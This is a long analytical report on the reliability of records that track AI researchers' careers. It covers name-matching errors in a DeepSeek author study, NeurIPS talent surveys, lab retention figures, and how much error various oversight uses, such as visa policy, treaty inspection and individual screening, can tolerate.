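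Another case, outside the 18, looks like a profile that merges two people. Zegart and Johnston give one author eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Optica, an optics society. College Towns found that the DeepSeek author earned both a bachelor's degree and a doctorate in China. The UCLA and Optica affiliations probably belong to an optics researcher with the same name. This author is one of only nine whom Zegart and Johnston count as having spent at least five years in the United States.

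College Towns also searched by name and could have made its own mistakes. But its results don't suggest that every US link is false. It found one DeepSeek author with a doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin and another who had been a visiting student at Stanford. Both universities are on Zegart and Johnston's list.

### Entries that only look doubtful

The 49 authors with US affiliations have links to 65 American institutions. These include several hospitals, the drug companies Pfizer, Amgen and Otsuka, and a fuel-cell manufacturer. One author has a link to Zero to Three, a charity for babies and toddlers.

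Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital, Otsuka and the hospital group Health First as current affiliations of DeepSeek authors. An unusual employer doesn't prove that an entry is wrong, because AI researchers work on medical images and drug design. But a current affiliation is harder to believe than a past one, since someone could have moved from a hospital to DeepSeek.

Two other entries, ORCID and Creative Commons, look like a different kind of error. Papers often print authors' ORCID iDs and a Creative Commons licence near the affiliations, and OpenAlex's program may have mistaken that text for an employer. "Capital University" in Ohio could be a misreading of a Beijing university with "Capital" in its name. Such mistakes can give someone a false American affiliation even if every paper in the profile is theirs.

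In a less obvious example, one core contributor did a doctorate in a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, but Zegart and Johnston put this person at Microsoft Research in Britain. OpenAlex may have matched the contributor to the wrong branch of the company, which would make study in China look like a move to Europe.

The prominence of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is also doubtful. Zegart and Johnston link 53 authors to the academy or one of its 153 affiliated institutions, and call it the centre of DeepSeek's network. College Towns found the education of 12 core contributors. None had studied at the academy itself, while four had studied at Peking University. Core contributors may differ from the rest of the team, but matching authors to an organisation that large will also produce many false matches.

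### Which way the errors push

Merged profiles make the home-trained share look too small, because a single foreign paper by a namesake can remove an author from the group. In an invented example, 140 of 201 authors have worked only in China, and 20 percent of those 140 have profiles that contain a foreign namesake's paper. The study would then count 112 authors as home-trained, or 56 percent instead of 70, and 28 of the 89 authors it counted as having been abroad would never have left.

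Split profiles have the opposite effect, because they can hide foreign affiliations. The hand check found several possible false US links and no clear case of a missed link, so merged profiles and wrong institutions are probably the bigger problem. But the check covered only a small group, and personal pages can leave out time abroad.

Liang has gone further, claiming that the people behind the V2 model were "all local". This doesn't fit Zegart and Johnston's data, which give affiliations for 28 of the 31 authors who worked on all five papers, including V2, and list half of those 28 as having spent time outside China. Liang had an interest in presenting the company as home-grown, but some of the foreign affiliations in the data are also wrong, including Liang's own.

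The findings about people returning from the United States depend on the least reliable records. A single paper with an American address, wrongly credited to a researcher, would look like a one-year stay, and 31 of the 49 US stays lasted one year. If the researcher then published in China, the false stay would look like a return.

In the update, the length of a US stay didn't predict whether someone returned. The two may be unrelated, but false links could also produce this result, because they tend to weaken relationships in the data.

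Even with perfect records of DeepSeek's authors, the study couldn't show how many Chinese researchers stay in the United States. It starts with people who worked for a Chinese company, so it leaves out nearly everyone who trained in the United States and stayed there. To measure retention, researchers would have to start with everyone who trained at American institutions and see where they went.

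Merged profiles can also make authors look more experienced by combining several people's papers. In 2025, authors with US affiliations averaged 101 publications, compared with about 49 for the rest. Zegart and Johnston treat the US-affiliated group as the most accomplished, but namesakes may account for part of the gap. They also use publication and citation counts to argue that DeepSeek's team was more experienced than people thought. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* describes a relatively young team that included current students. The median of 24 publications in the 2025 study is a better guide than the average of 61, because a few very large merged profiles can greatly raise an average.

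The update adds another reason for caution. In 2025, 14 of the 31 people listed on every paper had only Chinese affiliations, compared with 10 of 31 in the update. Four people are unlikely to have gained their first foreign affiliation in about a year while working at DeepSeek. OpenAlex was changing its author profiles during this period, and Zegart and Johnston changed their inclusion rule, so either change could explain the drop.

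The Hoover Institution's count of 31 people on all seven papers is puzzling. Everyone on all seven must also have been on the first five, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) omits at least one of the original 31 from its author list. The group should therefore have shrunk, unless the first study missed somebody.

The claim that at least half of DeepSeek's authors with known careers trained and worked only in China is fairly safe, and the real share may be higher. The study's findings on the number of returnees, the length of their stays and how their citations compare are much less reliable.

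### Checks that would settle it

A researcher with the underlying data could start with the cheapest checks and stop once the results were clear enough:

1. Compare each author's supposed current location with DeepSeek's own lists, including the one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This would take a few hours and catch people recorded abroad while still working at DeepSeek.
2. Report the results separately for research and engineering staff, and without authors known only by initials. If the share with US affiliations falls sharply, namesakes are a likely reason.
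3. Write a script to flag suspicious profiles, such as those with papers in both oncology and language models, or with full-time affiliations in two countries in the same year. A first paper from the early 1990s would also deserve a look. The script should only flag these profiles, because some unusual careers are real.
4. Count a US stay only if at least two papers support it, and publish the result beside the original figure. This would remove many stray papers, but also some real short visits.
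5. Check all 80 authors with US affiliations by hand, using theses, CVs and names in Chinese characters. At 20 minutes each with two independent checkers, this would take about 53 hours.
6. Do the same for 50 randomly chosen authors with only Chinese affiliations, to find foreign periods that split profiles have hidden. This would add about 33 hours.
7. Ask the remaining authors to confirm their own careers. This is the slowest check, and many might not reply, but it could settle cases where public records can't separate two people with the same name.

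## What existing trackers report about AI labs

Outsiders could check parts of the DeepSeek study name by name because the company publishes its author lists. Most trackers of AI talent release only percentages and ratios, but a reader can still ask whom they counted, how they linked their records and whether their figures are consistent with each other.

### Where NeurIPS authors work

The Carnegie Endowment found that 41 percent of the NeurIPS 2025 authors it traced worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022, 27 percent worked in China and 46 percent in the United States. The study's measure of origin is the country where a person earned their first degree. In 2025, 57 percent of the authors came from China, up from 46 percent in 2022, and 13 percent came from the United States. Of the Chinese-origin authors, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022.

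The sample contains 10,280 people, or 40 percent of the conference's authors, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). Their career histories came from OpenReview profiles. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the team processed the data with AI coding tools and had people check the results, but it gives no error rate. OpenReview already links each account to its owner's papers, so the team had little need to match people by name, and merged profiles should be much rarer than in the DeepSeek study. Out-of-date job histories are a more likely problem.

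The 10,280 authors may not be typical of the rest. Stan describes them as having a full history, from first degree to current employer, and people with incomplete profiles may work in different places. If the United States led China by more than about four percentage points among the other 60 percent of authors, it would also lead overall.

Comparisons with earlier years are even weaker. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) explains that researchers picked 175 papers at random from the 2019 conference and traced their 675 authors through LinkedIn and personal websites. The 2022 edition also used a small random sample, so some of the change since then could come from the new way of choosing authors. The US share in 2022 is also uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang, who also work at Carnegie, put it at 42 percent, so the fall since then is either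 8 or 12 points, depending on which estimate is used.

The 2019 study also recorded where each institution has its headquarters. Sheehan and Zhuang use this to decide which institutions are American, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing lab or Google DeepMind's London office counts as working for an American institution. Carnegie says the new edition keeps the earlier method. If that includes the headquarters rule, some of the 34 percent live outside the United States.

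### What "30 to 1" means

Carnegie also reports a 30 to 1 balance of talent flows between the two countries, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. According to Carnegie, the earlier figure means there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. This counts people by where they are, even if they moved there 20 years ago. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the same ratio in terms of researchers who "made the opposite journey", which a reader could easily mistake for moves made in 2025.

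The ratio depends on a very small number of US-origin researchers in China. About 5,900 people in the sample took their first degree in China, and 31 percent of them worked elsewhere, so at most about 1,830 were in the United States. At a ratio of 30 to 1, there were no more than 61 US-origin researchers in China, some of whom may be Chinese citizens who went to college in America and then returned home. In a random sample of 1,000 authors, the 2022 ratio would depend on about four people, so the fall from 46 to 30 could be chance.

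Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 seems to be the number working in the country minus the number who earned their first degrees there, rather than a yearly flow. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the US share of the sample as 34.2 percent, or about 3,516 people. Subtracting 2,145 leaves 1,371, or 13 percent of the sample, which matches the share with American first degrees. China's net loss of 1,729 fits the same calculation.

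### A second sample from the same conference

The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports a separate analysis of NeurIPS authors. The text version, *China is winning the AI talent race*, describes a random sample of 600 papers and the mix of AI and manual searches used to trace their almost 4,000 authors. The table combines results from 凤凰网 and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

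| | Carnegie Endowment | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 10,280 | Almost 4,000 |
| First degree in China | 57% | 51% |
| Working in China | 41% | About 37% |
| Chinese-educated authors who stayed | 69% | Nearly 70% |

Co-authors often work in the same country, so a sample of 4,000 authors from 600 papers is less informative than 4,000 authors chosen independently. In the worst case, it is only as informative as 600 independent authors, with a margin of error of about four points. An error of that size could explain the gap in where people work, but probably not the six-point gap in first degrees. Carnegie's reliance on complete profiles might have raised its figure.

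Both studies include many students. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30 percent in the West. *China AI Atlas*, an anonymous project that also uses OpenReview histories, counts 164 people in its 2015 doctoral cohort and 1,480 in its 2025 cohort. It notes that many recent graduates have not yet decided whether to stay abroad or return. The 69 and 70 percent figures show where people are at one moment, and a student in Beijing may still leave.

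Conference authors are also a poor stand-in for lab staff. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that only 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. 凤凰网 also cites the data company Digital Science, which counted all active AI researchers and found 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States. That is a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 among Carnegie's authors.

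*The Global AI Talent Tracker*, published by a website calling itself MacroPolo Archive, is best left out. It gives results from a supposed 2024 round, but Carnegie names 2022 as the previous edition and doesn't mention a 2024 round. The tracker puts the share of Chinese-educated researchers who stay in China at 11 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019, but Sheehan and Zhuang give 37 percent for 2019. It also gives 38 percent as the share of top researchers who took their first degree in China, while the site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, gives 47 percent as the share China trained.

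### Following 100 researchers by hand

Sheehan and Zhuang asked a narrower question that they could answer more reliably. The 2019 sample included 100 people who had earned their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions. In 2025 they looked up all 100 again and found 87 still at American institutions, 10 at Chinese ones and three elsewhere.

With so few people, a team can read each person's website instead of relying on a program. When someone had two affiliations, Sheehan and Zhuang used the one listed on the person's new research, and if both were listed, they checked which was the main one. So few people moved that even a few errors would matter. If a program had matched three of the people who stayed to namesakes in China, the number of returnees would have risen from 10 to 13.

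The small sample limits precision. If the 100 are typical of similar researchers, the share who stayed is probably between 79 and 92 percent, and the share who went to China between 5 and 17 percent. The study also compares only two dates, so it would miss anyone who went to China and came back between those dates. Because it classifies employers by headquarters, it could count someone who moved to an American company's Beijing office as having stayed.

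Unlike the DeepSeek study, this one measures retention, and its result doesn't conflict with Carnegie's 69 percent. The United States seems to keep most Chinese researchers who have settled there, while a growing share of new graduates never leave China.

### SignalFire's figures on labs

The most repeated figures on individual labs come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that manages about $3 billion. Its career database covers more than 650 million people. SignalFire invests in AI companies and uses the data to help them hire, so it benefits if people think the data is good.

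SignalFire measured the share of employees still at a company two years after joining. It was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic's figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023. It therefore excludes the thousands of people who joined later. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI unit separately.

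These rates come from LinkedIn profiles, which SignalFire warns may contain errors or incomplete dates. Late updates make retention look too high. If 25 of 100 hires leave within two years and five of those 25 have not updated their profiles, the measured rate is 80 percent instead of 75. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is also too small to mean much. If Anthropic's group had 200 people, the margin of error for its rate would be more than five points.

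SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. It doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the labs. If OpenAI had 1,500 engineers and Anthropic had 500, and 40 left OpenAI for Anthropic while five went the other way, the ratio of moves would be 8 to 1, but an OpenAI engineer would be only 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

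The report gives no number of moves, which makes a large difference to how precise the ratio is:

| Moves to Anthropic | Moves to OpenAI | Ratio | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 up to 31 to 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 | 4 to 1 up to 15 to 1 |

Either way, more engineers went to Anthropic than came back. The exact ratio of eight is much less certain. SignalFire published it in May 2025, and the text of its next annual report, SignalFire (2026), doesn't update it. But 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, presents it as a finding from February 2026. Rosters also need a clear definition of staff, because recruiting and HR, finance, and legal teams together make up 16.6 percent of employees at six labs, according to SignalFire (2026).

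### Two very different hiring ratios

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025) compares the number of engineers each company hires with the number it loses. OODA Loop lists the results. Nolan reports a similar ratio that Zeki Data calculated for research and advanced-engineering staff.

| | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire) | Research and engineering staff hired per leaver, 2025 (Zeki) |
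|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 |

SignalFire and Zeki rank the labs in the same order, but Zeki's figure for Anthropic is eight times SignalFire's. The two companies count different jobs and cover different periods, which probably explains some of the gap. Other published figures suggest that neither number is quite right.

Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff is growing by 152 percent a year, which would take a team of 100 to 252 in one year. At SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 hires per departure, about 90 people would leave during that year, or half of the average staff. That doesn't fit SignalFire's own finding that 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years. At Zeki's ratio of 22 hires per departure, only about seven people would leave, or 4 percent. The same growth combined with the two-year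 retention rate gives a ratio of about 9 to 1. This estimate is rough because growth and retention may have changed, but it suggests that SignalFire's ratio is too low for Anthropic and that Zeki may be missing some departures.

SignalFire left AI labs out of its long-term retention ranking because the labs were too new. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) makes the same point and adds that small headcounts make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to judge.

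### Where people leaving DeepMind went

In Zeki's August 2026 data, 25 percent of the research and engineering staff who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Nolan's article doesn't explain how Zeki matched its records. It warns that the headcounts may be too low but gives no error rate.

It also doesn't give the total number of people who left. If the total was 200, Anthropic gained 50 and Meta 42, and finding nine more people who went to Meta would reverse the order. It is safer to say that both labs were major destinations than that Anthropic was the leading one.

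DeepMind gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text), although Zeki reports a net loss because they made up 19.2 percent of leavers but only 15.6 percent of joiners. DeepMind was hiring roughly two people for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers, about 19 specialists left and 31 arrived. Their share of the team probably fell.

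A similar problem affects Zeki's regional figures. DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. DeepMind could have hired as many people as before and still lost share if its competitors hired more.

News reports support the general direction. Besides the moves by Jumper and Shazeer that Axios covered, Nolan names two more AlphaFold researchers who followed Jumper to Anthropic. But other outlets can introduce errors when they summarise the data. The description of The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) lists Jeff Dean among the researchers who joined Anthropic, but Dean left to start a company. A search agent collecting moves from the web could add this false move to its list, even though no database contained it.

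### Linking papers to payroll records

The strongest record linkage comes from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They joined research papers to confidential US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The papers came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large catalogue of publications. The matching worked in three steps:

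1. For each author, search Census records for people with a matching name who live within 50 miles of the institution on the paper.
2. Match the institution to an employer in the Census Bureau's business register, using its tax number where possible and its name and location otherwise.
3. Keep a person only if payroll records show a job with that employer within two years of the paper's publication.

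Suppose a paper names Wei Zhang at an American university, and four people with that name live nearby. The third step finds the right person if only one of them was on the university's payroll, but the method can still pick the wrong person if two were.

The team matched 63 percent of paper-author pairs, and at least one author on 81 percent of papers, but its account of the matching doesn't give the rate of false matches. About 16 percent of authors have only a single letter for their first or last name, which causes false matches. The method also misses people who live far from their institution, and doctoral students whose stipends don't appear in payroll records.

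A false link distorts the results less here than in most trackers. After the team identifies a person, all later jobs come from that person's payroll record, so an error brings in the wrong person's real career instead of joining two careers. Suppose 3.4 percent of academic researchers move to industry each year, 10 percent of links are false, and 10 percent of the wrongly linked people leave academia. The measured rate would be 4.1 percent. If each false link instead joined two people's records, and 90 percent of those joined records appeared to show a move, the measured rate would be 12 percent.

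The study found that 68 percent of AI researchers worked in industry by 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. Top pay also rose much faster in industry than in universities. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the best-paid 1 percent rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The gap grew about fivefold. Industry pay here excludes unexercised stock options and gains on shares.

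Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left academia for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities, which helps separate the effect of joining a company from the effect of changing jobs. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year than expected from the comparison group, and received over six times as many patents. Their pay was 63 percent higher. People who choose industry may still differ in ways the comparison misses, such as already planning to stop publishing.

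Because people publish fewer papers after moving to AI labs, they are the people a paper-based tracker is most likely to lose. Someone who had published two papers a year would publish about 0.7 a year after the move, so the average wait for the first paper from the new job would rise from six months to about 17 months.

These records can't settle the arguments about frontier labs, though. They stop in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and they count every employer outside higher education as "industry", even hospitals. Their definition of AI also covers data science and mathematical optimisation. Census rules prevent researchers from publishing figures for very small groups, which would probably rule out a count of moves from OpenAI to Anthropic.

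### Which findings have independent support

The finding that China's share of NeurIPS authors is growing is well supported, because Carnegie and The Economist chose their samples differently and reached similar results. The evidence that most Chinese-educated authors now stay in China is equally strong. But both studies sample only one conference, and neither measures the staff of frontier labs.

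Several kinds of evidence show researchers moving from DeepMind to Anthropic. SignalFire found this flow in LinkedIn profiles in 2025, Zeki found it again in 2026, and some of the best-known researchers announced their own moves. SignalFire and Zeki may share errors because both use public information, but the personal announcements don't depend on either database. SignalFire and Zeki also both rank Anthropic highest for hires per departure, but their ratios differ widely.

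The exact figures are less certain because each comes from a single source. The 8 to 1 ratio for OpenAI and Anthropic comes from SignalFire, no matter how many outlets repeat it, and the 25, 21 and 14 percent figures for people leaving DeepMind come from Zeki. The findings on pay, patents and publishing also come from one study, but they deserve more confidence because it uses payroll records, which show employers and earnings directly. However, they describe AI researchers in general, at a time when most of today's frontier labs were small or didn't exist.

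## Which oversight uses the results can support

A tracker with 97 percent of its links correct may be good enough for visa policy but far too unreliable for a decision about one researcher. An answer that depends on thousands of people can still be right when some links are wrong, but a single wrong link can invalidate an answer about one person. The table orders the uses by how much linkage error they can tolerate, from most to least. The last column is a rough judgment.

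| Use | Who would use it | Linkage error it can stand |
|---|---|---|
| National totals | Governments setting visa and education policy | Several percent of links, if the errors are random |
| Concentration of skill among labs | Competition authorities and researchers | Several percent, if coverage is similar at every lab |
| Departures of safety staff | Journalists, researchers and investors | One or two people per team |
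| Moves between labs and regulators | Journalists and watchdog groups | Some, if someone checks each move before publication |
| Signs of an undisclosed project | Intelligence agencies | Some, if the result is only a lead |
| Checks on an international agreement | Inspectors | Some, but the people who matter may be hiding |
| Decisions about one person | Funders, universities and employers | None |

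### National totals

Education and immigration officials mostly need totals. The Council of Economic Advisers counted degrees, so it didn't have to link records. It classed 154 of 2,320 academic fields as relevant to AI, and found that 59 percent of the doctorates in those fields in 2022 went to people who weren't US citizens. Degree counts don't show how many of these graduates later worked in the United States, which a tracker could help estimate.

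Suppose 75 percent of foreign graduates stay in the United States, but 5 percent of the tracker's links lead to the wrong person, and half of those people live in the United States. The tracker would report 0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 50, or 73.75 percent. Few visa policies would depend on a difference of about one point.

Errors that all go in the same direction distort the results more. For example, graduates who leave the United States without updating their profiles appear to have stayed. Definitions can matter even more. American universities awarded 205 doctorates labelled "Artificial intelligence" in 2022 and 1,484 in computer science, so counting both gives a total about eight times as large as counting only the AI doctorates.

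### Concentration of skill among labs

A competition authority might want to know whether a few companies employ most of the people who can build frontier models. Sales figures don't show this, and merger records can miss it too. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, on Schneier on Security, describes technology firms spending billions to hire start-ups' best staff without buying the companies. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could review Microsoft's hiring of much of the team at Inflection, a start-up, as a merger, then cleared it.

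The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. It reaches 10,000 when one company has a 100 percent share. The table applies the index to five invented labs under two tracking errors. In the first, the tracker assigns 5 percent of all staff to labs at random. In the second, it misses half of lab B's staff because lab B rarely publishes.

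| | True share | 5% assigned at random | Half of lab B missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 40% | 39.0% | 47.1% |
| Lab B | 30% | 29.5% | 17.6% |
| Lab C | 15% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Lab D | 10% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Lab E | 5% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Index | 2,850 | 2,767 | 3,010 |

The random errors barely change the result. The missing staff make lab A look much more dominant than it is and lab B look no bigger than lab C. An authority should therefore worry more about coverage than about false matches.

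False matches are a bigger problem for studies of who moves. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* uses OpenAlex data and reports that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to leave universities for industry. But a profile that merges several people combines their citations and is more likely to include both a university and a company. Merged profiles could therefore account for part of the link between citations and moving.

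Each lab's share of staff is also a poor measure of how closely the labs are connected. Axios describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem because top researchers often move between the labs. Knowledge could spread quickly among the labs even if one of them employed most of the staff.

### Departures of safety staff

Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and study how to keep them under control. If they leave a lab unusually fast, outsiders may want to ask why. Some give their reasons publicly. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) describes how Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised its safety practices.

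A tracker would record Coxon's resignation as one departure. It would miss the colleagues who endorsed the criticism and stayed, although their views may be better evidence of conditions inside the lab. Job profiles also rarely show whether a person resigned in protest, accepted a better offer or lost the job.

The groups are small enough for chance to mislead people. Suppose six of a lab's 40 safety researchers (15 percent) leave in a year, compared with 10 percent of other staff. Even if both groups were equally likely to leave, six or more safety researchers would leave in about one year in five. Two departures recorded by mistake would raise the total to eight, or 20 percent, which is twice the rate for other staff and could easily make a headline.

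Somebody can check all 40 people by hand, so linkage error is manageable here. It's harder to work out who does safety research when a lab gives most of its researchers and engineers the same job title. A lab can also cut its safety work without anyone leaving. After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, some members moved to other teams, and a tracker that records only employers would not count those moves as departures.

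### Moves between labs and regulators

Journalists and watchdog groups track people who move between government and the companies it regulates, partly because an official who hopes for a job at a lab may treat it leniently. People who move from labs into government also bring useful knowledge with them, so a high number of moves isn't necessarily bad.

Few people move from a regulator to a lab, so false matches can outnumber real ones. A tracker might compare 10,000 lab employees with the former staff of a small regulator, five of whom really moved to a lab. If it wrongly linked one lab employee in 1,000 to a former official with the same name, it would report 15 moves, ten of them false. Checking 15 cases takes only a few hours, and nobody should publish the list before that is done.

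The results also depend on how a tracker defines a move. Dean Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025, then worked at a think tank before joining OpenAI. A tracker that counted only direct moves from government to a lab would leave him out.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing papers

People hoping to detect a secret AI project from public records have a famous precedent. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Most Soviet nuclear research stopped when Germany invaded the following year, and Flyorov couldn't persuade colleagues or officials to restart it.

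Flyorov then noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

Flyorov was right about the Americans. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found no fission papers from Britain, the United States or Germany for two years, and thought the Germans must be working on a bomb too. Germany did have a uranium project but decided against building a bomb, as Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Flyorov therefore used the same kind of evidence to reach one correct conclusion and one that was at best half right.

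Some physicists had also tried to stop publication before any country decided to build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes a group that made a concerted attempt in spring 1939 to restrict knowledge of chain reactions because they foresaw how powerful nuclear weapons would be. At first, missing papers were therefore a sign of worried scientists more than of a weapons programme.

The letter's effect is uncertain. The MAUD report, a British report that judged a bomb feasible, had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote. Holloway says nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was advancing on Moscow and partly because Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. According to the summary published with a letter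 by Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports contributed to Stalin's decision. The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Flyorov also couldn't tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got or how a bomb would work. Two of his colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, learned more from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain. They used its calculation to estimate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium.

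Flyorov had advantages that a tracker of AI labs lacks. He knew the field well, and its leading researchers had published openly until they suddenly stopped. AI labs often withhold research for commercial reasons, so their silence is much weaker evidence of a secret project.

In a hypothetical example, one of 100 research groups starts a secret project, which has a 90 percent chance of making that group go quiet. If 5 percent of the other groups also go quiet for ordinary reasons, the chance that a given quiet group has the secret project is about 15 percent. If half of the others go quiet, it is about 2 percent.

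Hiring may be a better clue, for example if several specialists in one subject leave different labs and stop listing an employer. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could look for hiring in financial records. Scher also cites an estimate that researchers used the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end AI chips to develop about half of the technical innovations in two recent models. Nobody has a reliable way to find every group of chips that small, so the people may be easier to notice than the hardware.

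### Checks on an international agreement

Some researchers want governments to agree to limit AI development, and each government would need to know whether the others were complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban research that leads towards AI much smarter than people. Governments would monitor the employment of researchers who used to work on banned subjects or still work on closely related ones. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

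The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for monitoring employment. That suggests a tracker could be used to find former lab researchers who are out of work and might need a job offer, as well as to catch violators.

Governments would first have to decide whom to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the 2,708 contributors named for six models and allowed for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that don't give enough detail. This method counts people twice if they moved between labs and appear on both lists. It also includes the annotators and compliance staff on DeepSeek's list. Even the count for one model is uncertain. Scher and colleagues count 559 authors for Meta's Llama 3, while *Verifying International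 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives 529 contributors after leaving out external collaborators.

The estimate now looks low, because Zeki alone tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering. Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands reasonable, within a range from thousands to the tens of millions reached by including all software engineers.

Finding violators among those people would be difficult. In an invented example, inspectors follow 20,000 people, and 2 percent disappear from public view each year for ordinary reasons, such as parental leave or a job at a company that publishes nothing. If a secret project recruits 50 others and they all disappear, the inspectors have a list of about 450 people, 11 percent of whom are in the project. A careful government would tell its 50 recruits to keep their old job profiles active, and then none of them would be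 on the list.

The agreement itself would also make it harder for a tracker to pick out unusual moves. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, so thousands of people might leave the labs within a few months. Inspectors would most need the tracker during that period.

Baker and colleagues therefore rely on other ways of learning from staff, namely whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They treat public information such as news and social media posts as a supplement, because it covers too little or is too easy for a violator to get around. Scher lists several more checks on staff:

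- At least five employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way or planned. Scher says this would be cheap but wouldn't stop a highly competent adversary.
- Auditors could work full-time inside high-risk organisations, much as resident inspectors have worked at American nuclear power plants since 1978.
- Inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, or require researchers to work in secure rooms without personal devices.
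- Undercover officers could offer jobs on a fake secret project to find people willing to break the rules.

These checks could be misused for political repression, as Scher acknowledges.

A public roster could still help inspectors choose whom to interview. A false match would do less harm there than in an automated system, because an interviewer can ask whether the person wrote the paper or held the job.

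### Decisions about one person

Funders and universities already use publication data to decide whether a researcher has risky foreign ties. They compare the institutions listed on a researcher's papers with government lists of organisations linked to foreign militaries, weapons programmes or sanctions. Some buy software that does this. A match can delay a grant or start an investigation.

In July 2026 OpenAlex explained how its own errors could affect this screening. Its staff started with watch lists from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, and found 192 of the listed organisations in the Research Organization Registry by matching both name and country. About 4.24 million works in OpenAlex were linked to one of these organisations. The staff searched the affiliation texts behind those links for unrelated organisations with similar names and removed 6,191 wrong links, an average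 of about 32 per matched organisation.

The mistaken matches were between organisations with similar names. OpenAlex linked Engineering-Physics, Inc. to a Russian Institute of Engineering Physics, and the "System Equipments" division of Asahi Engineering, a Japanese company, to a Chinese entity whose registered name is essentially "System Equipment". A small American biotechnology firm had no entry in the registry, so the program matched it to a Russian institute with a nearly identical acronym. None of the three had any connection to the listed organisation it was matched to.

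Only a small share of the texts were wrong in this way, but the share of researchers at risk of a false flag could be higher or lower, because one text may appear on a single paper or on thousands. The check also covered only one kind of error, and only organisations in the registry. It didn't cover papers credited to the wrong author, which can give a researcher a false link even when every institution is correct.

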